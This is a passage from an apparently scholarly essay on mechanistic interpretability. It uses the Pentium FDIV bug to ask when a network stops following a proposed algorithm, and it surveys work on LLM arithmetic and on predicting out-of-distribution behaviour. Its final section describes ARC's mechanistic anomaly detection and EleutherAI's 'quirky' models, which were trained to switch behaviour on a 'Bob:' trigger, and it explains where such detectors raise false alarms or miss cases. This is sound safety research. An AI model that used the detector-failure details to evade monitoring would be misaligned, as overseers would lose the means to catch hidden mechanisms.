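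- Look up a quotient digit q, which can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, in a table with 2,048 entries.
- Subtract q × d from p.
- Multiply the result by 4.

The digit can be inexact, because a negative digit in the next step can correct one that was slightly too large. It only has to be close enough to keep p between −8d/3 and 8d/3. If p falls outside those limits, later digits cannot correct the error.

Five table entries that should contain 2 contain 0. Intel blamed a script that had left them out. *Intel's $475 million error* argues that the engineers instead put the upper boundary of the table in the wrong place. That mistake left out 16 entries, these five and 11 others that have no effect on any division.

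*Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) follows the error through the registers, using the example of a divisor of 9/8 and a partial remainder of 3. Real failures come very close to this boundary case.

| | Correct table | Faulty table |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 2 | 0 |
| Remainder after subtraction | 3/4 | 3 |
| After multiplying by 4 | 3 | 12, which the chip reads as −4 |
| Next digit | 2 | 0 |
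| After multiplying by 4 again | 3 | −16, which the chip reads as 0 |

The chip misreads 12 because this register can hold only values from −8 to just under 8. After two steps, the whole remainder of 3 is lost. The rest of the division works correctly. Pratt points out that the chip selects the same digits it would have selected if someone had subtracted 3 from the remainder beforehand. Near the other four critical divisors, the loss is 4 instead of 3.

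The errors therefore follow a pattern. Multiplying the faulty quotient by the divisor gives a number that differs from the dividend by a power of two, or by three times a power of two. In the best-known example, 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, the difference is 256, or 2⁸, which is a relative error of about 1 in 16,000.

How often the chip fails depends heavily on the inputs. Pratt gives a rate of one in 9 billion for random divisions at the usual double precision. When the inputs are whole numbers below 100, each reduced by a millionth, about one division in 400 has a relative error of at least a millionth. A failure requires a divisor just below one of five values, such as 30/16, and 14.999999 becomes such a divisor when the chip scales it. Engineers believed that no division could reach the missing table entries, so even tests of every entry they thought reachable would have missed the flaw.

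### Different outputs and different procedures

The premise that the network "does something else" can mean that its output differs from the algorithm's, or that it follows a different procedure throughout. When the Pentium gets a division wrong, only the first is true. The chip still looks up a digit, subtracts and multiplies by 4, and only the digit from the faulty table entry and the overflow that follows are wrong. A wrong output shows that something departed from the algorithm, but only internal evidence can show whether it was one step or the whole procedure.

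In the Pentium's case, the failures helped identify the algorithm. Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed similar circuits at another company, studied a list of the chip's wrong answers. The powers of two in them suggested division in base 4, and the rarity of the errors suggested a particular kind of adder. Coe built a simulation on this basis. It predicted most of the known errors and led to much larger ones than Nicely had found. Pratt compares the errors to the scattered particles that physicists use to infer what happens in an accelerator.

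The premise about the weights is true but proves little. Every division uses the same transistors, but the missing entries don't affect a division that doesn't use them. Every step of such a division follows the correct algorithm. Fixed hardware can also run different procedures on different inputs, as any laptop does. Fixed weights can too. In the model that copies X₄ when X₁ and X₂ are equal and X₃ otherwise, only the values change between inputs. The conclusion requires showing that the weights carry out the same computation on every input, which is usually the question under investigation.

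One could reply that the Pentium always ran a different algorithm, division with a faulty table. That description is correct on every input and more informative, because it predicts the errors. But both algorithms take the same steps whenever a division avoids the five entries, so there is no reason to call the correct algorithm false there. The account that names X₂ in the first five-variable model is different, because the true description of that model contradicts it even on the inputs where their outputs agree.

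### Whether a network can miscompute

Engineers describe the Pentium as a divider that makes mistakes. A researcher might similarly say that a network runs the proposed algorithm but miscomputes on some inputs. Philosophers have written relatively little about miscomputation. In 2013, Fresco and Primiero wrote that one can identify a miscomputation when a computing system fails at the purpose it was designed for. Tucker, in *Miscomputing Individualistically*, objects that this is too broad, because to miscompute is to compute something other than what one should. A computer with a dead battery fails at its purpose, but it doesn't miscompute, because it computes nothing.

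In Tucker's view, a system's internal structure determines what it computes, while something outside it, such as the designer's intentions, determines what it should compute. An engineer may intend to build a device that computes one function but build one that computes another. The device computes the second function on every input, including those where the two functions have the same value. On this view, the Pentium never computed exact division.

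This partly supports the argument that the algorithm was never the mechanism, but only for the function as a whole. It leaves open which steps the chip performed on a particular division. It also shows why researchers cannot defend a proposed algorithm just by calling the failures miscomputations. The developers' intentions may define the right answer, but the proposed algorithm is a hypothesis about what the network does. If the network does something else on an input, the hypothesis is wrong about that input, whatever the network was supposed to do.

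Tucker sets aside one relevant complication. A fragile vase packed in Styrofoam does not break, because the packaging masks its fragility. A network might likewise have a mechanism whose effect another component hides. The hypothesis could then be right about the mechanism even though it predicts the wrong output.

### Competence and performance

Linguists have long used a similar idea. In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge. English speakers get lost in sentences with several nested clauses, although the grammar they know allows such sentences. Chomsky attributed failures like this to limits on memory and attention. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction, because a machine may have an ability and still fail a test of it.

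Block sharpens the distinction by separating dispositions from capacities. Roughly, a disposition consists of statements of the form "if input i occurs, the system gives output o". The statements for a capacity also include an internal state: "if the system is in state s and input i occurs, it gives output o". A paralyzed person can have the capacity to answer a question without the disposition to do so.

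One objection is that this can excuse any failure, since a defender of an algorithm can always say that the network has the right competence but some internal condition kept it from showing. Block concedes that the distinction needs clarification about which internal states may appear in the statements. If any state may appear, the distinction is empty, because for almost any wrong answer one could find some setting of the activations that makes the network give the right one.

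Limiting the permitted changes makes the claim testable. The same change should work across many inputs, and it should not supply the answer. Pencil and paper meet these conditions for a person who loses track of a long sum, because they provide memory but no arithmetic. Friedman and colleagues' test on bracket models comes close to meeting them. They put all the attention on the highest-ranked position, which applied the same rule to every input and did not supply the right bracket. Accuracy on deeper nesting rose slightly, which is some evidence that the model could often find the right bracket but failed to use it.

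Better answers after a change don't show that a model can run an algorithm unless the change leaves every step of that algorithm in place. GPT-2's indirect-object circuit outperforms the full model on sentences that mention the recipient twice, but only because ablation removes a signal that the proposed algorithm needs.

### Four ways to break down

Four hypothetical machines each add two whole numbers from 0 to 127. All four are right when the sum is at most 127 and 256 too low when it is larger, so 68 + 60 comes out as −128. Someone who has seen only small sums proposes that each machine runs binary addition with carries.

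| Kind of breakdown | What the machine does with 12 + 13 | What it does with 68 + 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Values out of range | adds with carries | adds with carries, but its register reads 128 as −128 |
| Interference | adds with carries | adds with carries and gets 128, but another part subtracts 256 |
| Takeover | adds with carries | finds −128 in a stored list |
| Coincidence | finds 25 in a stored list | finds −128 in a stored list |

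The machines agree on every input, so neither their successes nor their failures can tell them apart. A researcher has to look inside.

**Values out of range.** Failures caused by out-of-range values support a domain restriction. The same parts carry the algorithm's variables on successful and failing inputs, and the variables have the right values until an identifiable step, where one exceeds what its part can hold or what later parts can process. If this diagnosis is right, bringing the value back into range should restore the correct answer. Terje Mathisen and Cleve Moler did this for the Pentium with software that detects risky divisors and multiplies the dividend and divisor by the same constant before dividing. Pratt reports that the chip never performs an erroneous division with this precaution. The equality network's failure at 200 is similar, since the same units still compute the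 differences but the final weights don't work for their ratio.

In cases of **interference**, the algorithm's result is present inside the network, but another component changes the output. A researcher should be able to read off the result before the interference occurs, and swapping a variable should still change that result as the algorithm predicts. Holding the other component at its usual value should restore the output. For the indirect-object circuit, a researcher could test uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's suggestion about romantic contexts by holding the components outside the circuit at their usual values, one at a time. If they are right, holding one of these components should bring the full model back into agreement with the circuit.

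Interference supports the claim that the network contains the mechanism and that the mechanism works when nothing disturbs it, but it counts against the stronger claim that the algorithm describes everything that determines the output.

In a **takeover**, swaps in the parts aligned with the algorithm no longer affect the output on the failing inputs, while swaps somewhere else do. The algorithm can still be correct for the other inputs. The case for restricting it to those inputs is stronger if the researcher also finds what determines which mechanism the network uses, because this gives the boundary of the algorithm's domain.

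A difference in parts does not prove that another mechanism has taken over. When Intel corrected the Pentium's division error, it filled all the unused entries in the lookup table with 2, which also made the table simpler to build. The new circuit uses 74 rows of transistors instead of 112, and its logical terms are completely different, but both chips run the same division algorithm. A takeover can also be partial, as in Gemma, where the influence of position on the answer changes gradually along a list.

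The decisive evidence of coincidence comes from inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree. In the fourth machine, nothing carries a one, even when it computes 12 + 13. In a trained network, a researcher can look for swaps on which the proposed variable and a rival predict different answers, check which inputs the site depends on, or remove the site and see whether the behavior persists. One example of coincidence is GPT-2's site for "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", which carried only o₃.

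Of the four kinds of breakdown, only coincidence justifies the conclusion that the algorithm was never the mechanism. A failure on a new input may lead a researcher to suspect coincidence, but the other three kinds can produce exactly the same failure. Failures on new inputs therefore cannot establish that the algorithm was never the mechanism without evidence from the original inputs.

### Addition by many small rules

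Addition in language models is a harder case because researchers disagree about what the mechanism is. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B. They used only numbers that the model reads and writes as single units, which for Llama 3 8B are 0 to 1,000.

A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt. The MLP layers from about the middle of the network onward produce the answer at that position. The whole circuit has an average faithfulness score of 0.96. About 200 neurons in each of these MLP layers, or 1.5 percent, are enough for high faithfulness. For each operation, about 45 percent of the important neurons matter only for that operation.

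Many of these neurons respond to simple numerical patterns. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one of the two numbers, such as being even. No single rule determines the answer, but several together can. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those from 140 to 160, and a third raises those that end in 8. Only 158 gets a boost from all three, so it receives the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of simple rules a "bag of heuristics".

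They sorted neurons into types of rule by comparing the prompts that activate a neuron most with the prompts to which the rule applies. An overlap above 0.6 counted as a match, and 91 percent of the most important neurons matched at least one type. They then tested the types by ablation:

- **One type at a time.** Setting all neurons of one type to zero lowered accuracy on the prompts to which the rule applies by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent. On other prompts, accuracy usually fell less.
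- **One prompt at a time.** They removed neurons whose rules apply to a given prompt. This did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons whose rules do not apply. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they tested.

These results come from prompts that the models answer correctly, which makes them better evidence against column addition than wrong answers would be. If the account is right, Llama 3 does not get 158 by column addition, and its answers match that method's by coincidence in the sense above.

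The evidence has limits. The researchers chose the types of rule by looking at activation patterns, and a neuron with an overlap of 0.6 could also do other things. The ablations show that the neurons matter for the prompts they respond to, but they don't show that adding up the rules predicts the model's answer after a swap. Nikankin and colleagues also warn that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently, because the methods people use depend on separate digits.

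### Accounts with more structure

Other researchers have found more order in the same kind of computation. Several groups have identified mathematical algorithms in small models trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Zhou and colleagues (2024) proposed that larger language models add with Fourier features, which rise and fall at regular intervals as a number grows. A feature with an interval of 10, for example, depends only on the last digit. Nikankin and colleagues accept this finding but regard it as part of a larger mechanism, and they note that Zhou and colleagues studied models with extra arithmetic training.

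In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark made a stronger claim about three models without such training, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. They proposed that the models represent each number on a helix, which combines the number's size with several repeating features. In their account, the models add two numbers by combining their rotations, much as one would add the angles of two clock hands.

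The accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. In both, the model combines rough information about the size of the result with information about remainders. A neuron that favors results ending in 8 could be one of the rules in a bag, or one of the parts that read the answer off a helix. The accounts differ over whether a common structure coordinates the neurons. If one does, replacing one number's representation with that of a number 7 larger should raise the answer by 7, whatever the other number is. If the neurons are only a loose collection of rules, there is no reason to expect this to work equally well for all inputs.

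Later work has not produced good evidence for the school method. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mueller and colleagues found only a mediocre fit for a "carry the one" variable, and the model hardly needs the subspace that Sutter and colleagues aligned with that variable.

In every pair of addition variants that Rai and colleagues compared, at least one variant's circuit transferred to the other. This result fits a bag of heuristics just as well as a single general method such as the helix, because the smallest parts in their circuits are attention heads and entire MLP layers. Two sums can use the same layers but activate different neurons in them.

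A wrong sum also means something different for each proposed algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the prompts it got wrong, so a shortage of rules did not cause the failures. But together those neurons supported the correct answer slightly less than they did on the prompts it got right. If the model adds by heuristics, these failures resemble the first kind of machine, in which the usual parts are at work but produce an unsuitable value. They are not lapses in column addition, because the neurons show no sign of that procedure on the correct sums either.

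## Whether an identified mechanism predicts behavior on new inputs

The helix and the bag of heuristics both account for the sums researchers used to develop them, but they predict different results for swaps nobody has tried. New cases can also help decide between the two readings of a breakdown. An algorithm that explains a network within a domain should predict what the network does on untested inputs in that domain. If the algorithm was never the mechanism, such predictions rest only on the pattern of past outputs.

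In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) call most work in mechanistic interpretability descriptive and want AI researchers to make more predictions. They give Darwin as an example to follow. In 1862, he examined an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimeters long and predicted that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

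Correct predictions help test a proposed mechanism when rival accounts predict different results. For example, correct sums are little evidence that a network is adding if the problems fall within the range of a stored list of sums, because the list would give the same answers.

### From faces to arrows

Geiger, Harding and Icard require more from an explanation when a task extends beyond one fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, as most tasks do.

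Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who solves the hierarchical equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. A psychologist proposes that the child uses the two-step algorithm, in which nothing is specific to faces. If the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the psychologist should expect correct answers when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, they would conclude that the original test did not measure the general ability. The internal state that seemed to represent sameness would, at best, represent sameness within a limited domain.

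The prediction works only if the child treats arrows as new values of variables already in use, so it matters how a system encodes the algorithm. For example, suppose the hand-built equality network receives the two shapes as 0 and 1. It answers correctly if up and down arrows are encoded as 2 and 3, but if they are encoded as 0 and 200, it fails whenever both pairs are unequal, because the difference between the arrows is 200 times the difference between the shapes.

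The lookup-table translations behind the triviality theorem do worse, because they have no entry for an arrow and so give no prediction about it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard start from three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. These conditions are weak, because under a suitable translation even their circuit that computes the answer in one step meets all three for "the first pair is equal". They report that the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2007) requires more, holding that we are justified in saying that a system represents something only if the representation plays a pivotal role in how the system generalizes.

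They find this sensible when the aim is to predict new cases on a broad task, but it seems too strict as a general rule. A network that only ever receives 81 inputs has no generalization to explain, yet swaps can still show that it compares the two pairs.

We might expect algorithms and generalization to go together because a learner that has to handle unseen cases needs a compact general method, and people look for the same kind of method when they describe a task. There is suggestive evidence that networks begin to generalize as an algorithm gradually replaces memorized answers in their hidden layers.

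### Predicting which answers are right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this connection in Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct. Icard is an author of both papers. They used five tasks for which earlier research had proposed at least part of a mechanism:

- **Names.** The model outputs the name that a sentence does not repeat.
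- **Prices.** It decides whether an item's price lies between two limits.
- **Cities.** It names the country a city is in.
- **Exam questions.** It answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects.
- **Harry Potter.** Its instructions forbid any answer about the books, and it then has to say which book a passage comes from.

For prices, the algorithm has two intermediate variables, "above the lower limit" and "below the upper limit", and the answer is "yes" if both are true. Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search to locate such variables on familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. They then made changes that reduced the model's accuracy but affected only features the algorithm ignores, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. The task was to predict which of the model's answers were right.

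They proposed two methods. The first, counterfactual simulation, takes the new prompt as the source and familiar, correctly answered prompts as bases. It replaces the variable's value in each base with its value from the source and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Suppose the answer to a new names prompt is the person mentioned second. Putting its position variable into "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should change the answer from "Mary" to "John". If this works on many bases, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is right.

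In the other method, value probing, Huang and colleagues train a classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value from its subspace. On a new prompt, the score is the classifier's confidence in the most likely value, so the method needs no swaps at test time. The score should be low when the activations fall between the known values or far outside them.

One baseline was the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the words it outputs. The others were probes, which are classifiers trained on examples of right and wrong answers. Some probes used activations at the last word of the prompt, and others used activations outside the located variable.

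The measure is AUC-ROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. These are the results for one change to each task:

| Change | Model's accuracy | Confidence, best version | Probe, last word | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: lira sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
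| Names: Chinese poets | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Cities: Japanese template | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Exam: extra option "The correct answer is A" | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation scored highest on eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84 percent over earlier methods. On ordinary dollar prompts, the last-word probe had scored higher than counterfactual simulation (0.955 against 0.907). Whatever the probe detected correlated with correct answers in dollars but hardly at all in lira.

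The advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence scores grew with the size of the change. In one version of the cities task, the prompt begins with two example cities from one country. With examples from Vietnam, accuracy barely changed, and the best confidence score predicted as well as counterfactual simulation (0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell from 90 to 72 percent, and the best confidence score dropped to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

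Value probing was less reliable. It scored 0.777 on lira prices but only 0.611 on Chinese names.

### When the variable is missing

These results are evidence that the match between the located variables and the model was not a coincidence. If a site worked on familiar prompts only by chance, we would not expect it to predict success with a new currency. The results also suggest defining the algorithm's domain by the network's internal state, so that the algorithm applies wherever its variable has the expected effect. As with the autoencoder classifier for lists, one has to run the network to learn whether an input qualifies.

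Huang and colleagues predict only whether an answer is right, which is less informative than predicting what the network will do. If the variable is missing, the algorithm does not predict the output. For a yes-or-no question about prices, knowing that the answer is wrong reveals which answer the model gave, but not how the model reached it. A low score could come from several kinds of breakdown, such as another mechanism taking over or a value that later layers cannot process.

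The variable's presence doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. With a score of 0.856, about one in seven pairs of lira prompts has the wrong answer ranked above the right one. Huang and colleagues also sometimes infer the variable's value from the model's own answer, in which case a model that misreads a price but then applies the algorithm perfectly would look reliable.

For several tasks, the algorithm also describes very little of the computation. In the cities task, the intermediate variable is the country, which is the answer itself. Counterfactual simulation therefore tests whether a robust representation of the answer exists partway through the network, and provides little evidence about how the model found it. The prices task is the better test because its two comparisons are real intermediate steps, but its result depends on how one scores the swaps. Extracting the "yes" or "no"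 from the model's reply gives the score of 0.856. A simpler version, which uses the probabilities of the reply's opening words, scored 0.624, no better than confidence.

The method did worse on tasks that researchers understood less well. On ordinary exam questions it scored 0.785, while confidence scored 0.810. These questions share only the multiple-choice format, so the proposed algorithm covers selecting an option but not the algebra or law needed to decide which one.

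Even so, fit and prediction went together. On familiar prompts, alignments with a higher IIA generally gave better predictions of which answers were right.

### Sums written in words

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, looked for a similar link without proposing an algorithm. They gave 13 models the same addition and subtraction problems in numerals, such as "44 + 22 =", and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4 percent for numerals, 36.4 for English, 17.9 for Spanish and 6.8 for Italian.

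For each model and format, they estimated how much each MLP unit contributed to the model's preference for its own answer over the one it gave when plus and minus were swapped. They took the top 1 percent of units as the circuit. Because this method never uses the correct answer, it works even when the model is usually wrong.

The English circuit shared the most units with the numeric one. Its average overlap was 0.145, compared with 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.005. Models with more overlap were also more accurate in English and Spanish, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.58. The correlation for Italian was 0.47, which was not statistically significant with only 13 models.

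De Varda and colleagues then measured how strongly each worded problem engaged the numeric circuit. Answers were almost always wrong when the circuit was barely engaged, and more likely to be right, but still uncertain, when it was strongly engaged. They conclude that one can predict failure more confidently than success. This is partly because the worded problems are hard. A typical model gets about 93 percent of the Italian ones wrong, so someone who predicted failure every time would usually be right.

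In Llama 3.1 8B, a simpler signal, the model's uncertainty about its next word, predicted correctness at least as well as engagement of the circuit did. Uncertainty accounted for 11.9 percent of the variation in correctness on English problems and 20.4 percent on Spanish problems, while engagement accounted for 11.0 and 5.3 percent. Engagement still added information that uncertainty lacked.

De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they identified the units in their circuits but not the algorithm those units carry out, so their results are consistent with either a helix or a bag of heuristics. The model might also fail before doing any arithmetic, if it does not convert "forty-four" into a form that the numeric circuit can use. The child with arrows would face the same problem.

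Internal evidence does not always improve predictions. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* describes a system that finds unexpected behavior in language models and tests explanations of it by editing the prompts. AI agents with tools for reading activations predicted the effects of these edits no better than agents that read only the transcript. This result is compatible with that of Huang and colleagues, who worked on narrow tasks and began with variables that had already been tested with swaps.

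### Stating where a claim should hold

A prediction about new inputs can fail only if the claim behind it specifies the inputs on which it should hold. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them, and found that roughly half can be read as stronger than the method supports. One common pattern was generalizing from a single distribution of inputs. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and they accept that such wording may be a convention of the field.

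They compare the problem to two iron filings, only one of them magnetized. The filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Likewise, the inputs and interventions a researcher uses determine which explanations of a network the researcher can tell apart.

Some interpretability researchers would rather judge their methods by success on practical proxy tasks than by whether they uncover the true mechanism. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports wider conclusions only if it rules out mechanisms that would pass the proxy and fail on the real goal. They hope that researchers could use the theory of transportability, which covers when a causal effect found in one setting carries over to another, to predict which prompts a model edit will work on before making it, but this is still a research question.

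Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish showing that a part matters from explaining what it does. In their example, temporarily silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupts the birds' song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect came partly from the shock to other regions, so it did not show what the silenced region itself does. They advise researchers to state which operation a part performs and to derive predictions from it, including which later quantities should change and which should stay the same.

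They also recommend testing how well a claim holds under different conditions, because a description may fail at one level and hold at another. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, the heads carried over to new sentences but the list of connections did not.

A claim that follows this advice could read: "In Llama 3 8B Instruct, a direction in layers 11 and 12 records whether a price is below the upper limit. Swapping it between dollar prompts with prices from 0 to 20 changes the answer as the two-comparison algorithm predicts." A failure on prompts in lira would not refute this claim, but it would refute one that covers all currencies. The narrower claim is less likely to be wrong, but it also predicts less. Both proposals are about method, and neither includes a test of whether claims written this way prove more accurate.

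### A failed explanation as an alarm

In 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed using such failures to detect anomalies. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. Normally, it predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, but it might also predict that picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The proposal is to find the explanation for the model's predictions on ordinary inputs, then check whether the same explanation accounts for its prediction on each new input. If it doesn't, the input counts as an anomaly.

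This differs from looking for strange inputs, because a model may process a strange input in the usual way or an ordinary-looking input in an unusual way.

The proposal makes demanding assumptions. It requires a precise notion of explanation, which ARC did not yet have, and a way to find explanations for large models. It also requires ordinary data in which bad reasons, such as tampering, account for less than a small share ε of the behavior, and an explanation that divides into separate mechanisms.

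ARC then considers every set of mechanisms that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behavior on ordinary data. It flags a new input if any of these sets fails to explain the prediction. Suppose three mechanisms account for 90, 8 and 2 percent of ordinary cases. If ε is 5 percent, every qualifying set contains the two larger mechanisms, so ARC flags an input only when the smallest mechanism produces the prediction. If ε is 10 percent, the largest mechanism qualifies by itself, so ARC also flags inputs when the second-largest produces the prediction.

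An explanation with the wrong variable would also mislead the detector, because an alarm is informative only if the explanation was right about the ordinary inputs. The explanation that names X₂ in the first five-variable model fails on (1, 0), so the detector would report an anomaly although the model used the same mechanism as always. The model that switches between X₄ and X₃ does change its mechanism on (1, 0), but its output still equals X₁, so a detector that compared only outputs with the rule "copy the first input" would miss the change.

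ARC regards another false alarm as more serious. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the training data, a clever new defense against a thief would also be an unusual reason for the diamond to appear on camera. One commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the post (2022) thought most important cases would look like this. ARC suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A successful defense affects both sensors for the same reason, that the diamond is safe, whereas a thief has to tamper with each sensor separately.

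The talk *Heuristic Arguments* describes a later version. It searches for features that causally explain a model's good performance on ordinary data, then looks for unusual values of those features. Value probing does something similar on a small scale by treating activations far from the known values as a sign of error.

The nonprofit research group EleutherAI has tested anomaly detection on "quirky" language models. According to its *MAD research update*, the group trained these models to answer accurately when a prompt begins with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule when it begins with "Bob:". In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, detectors that used internal features separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks but not on all. The detectors looked for activations that differed from those in the training environment, without first explaining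 the model's ordinary answers, so these experiments did not test the assumption that researchers can find such an explanation.
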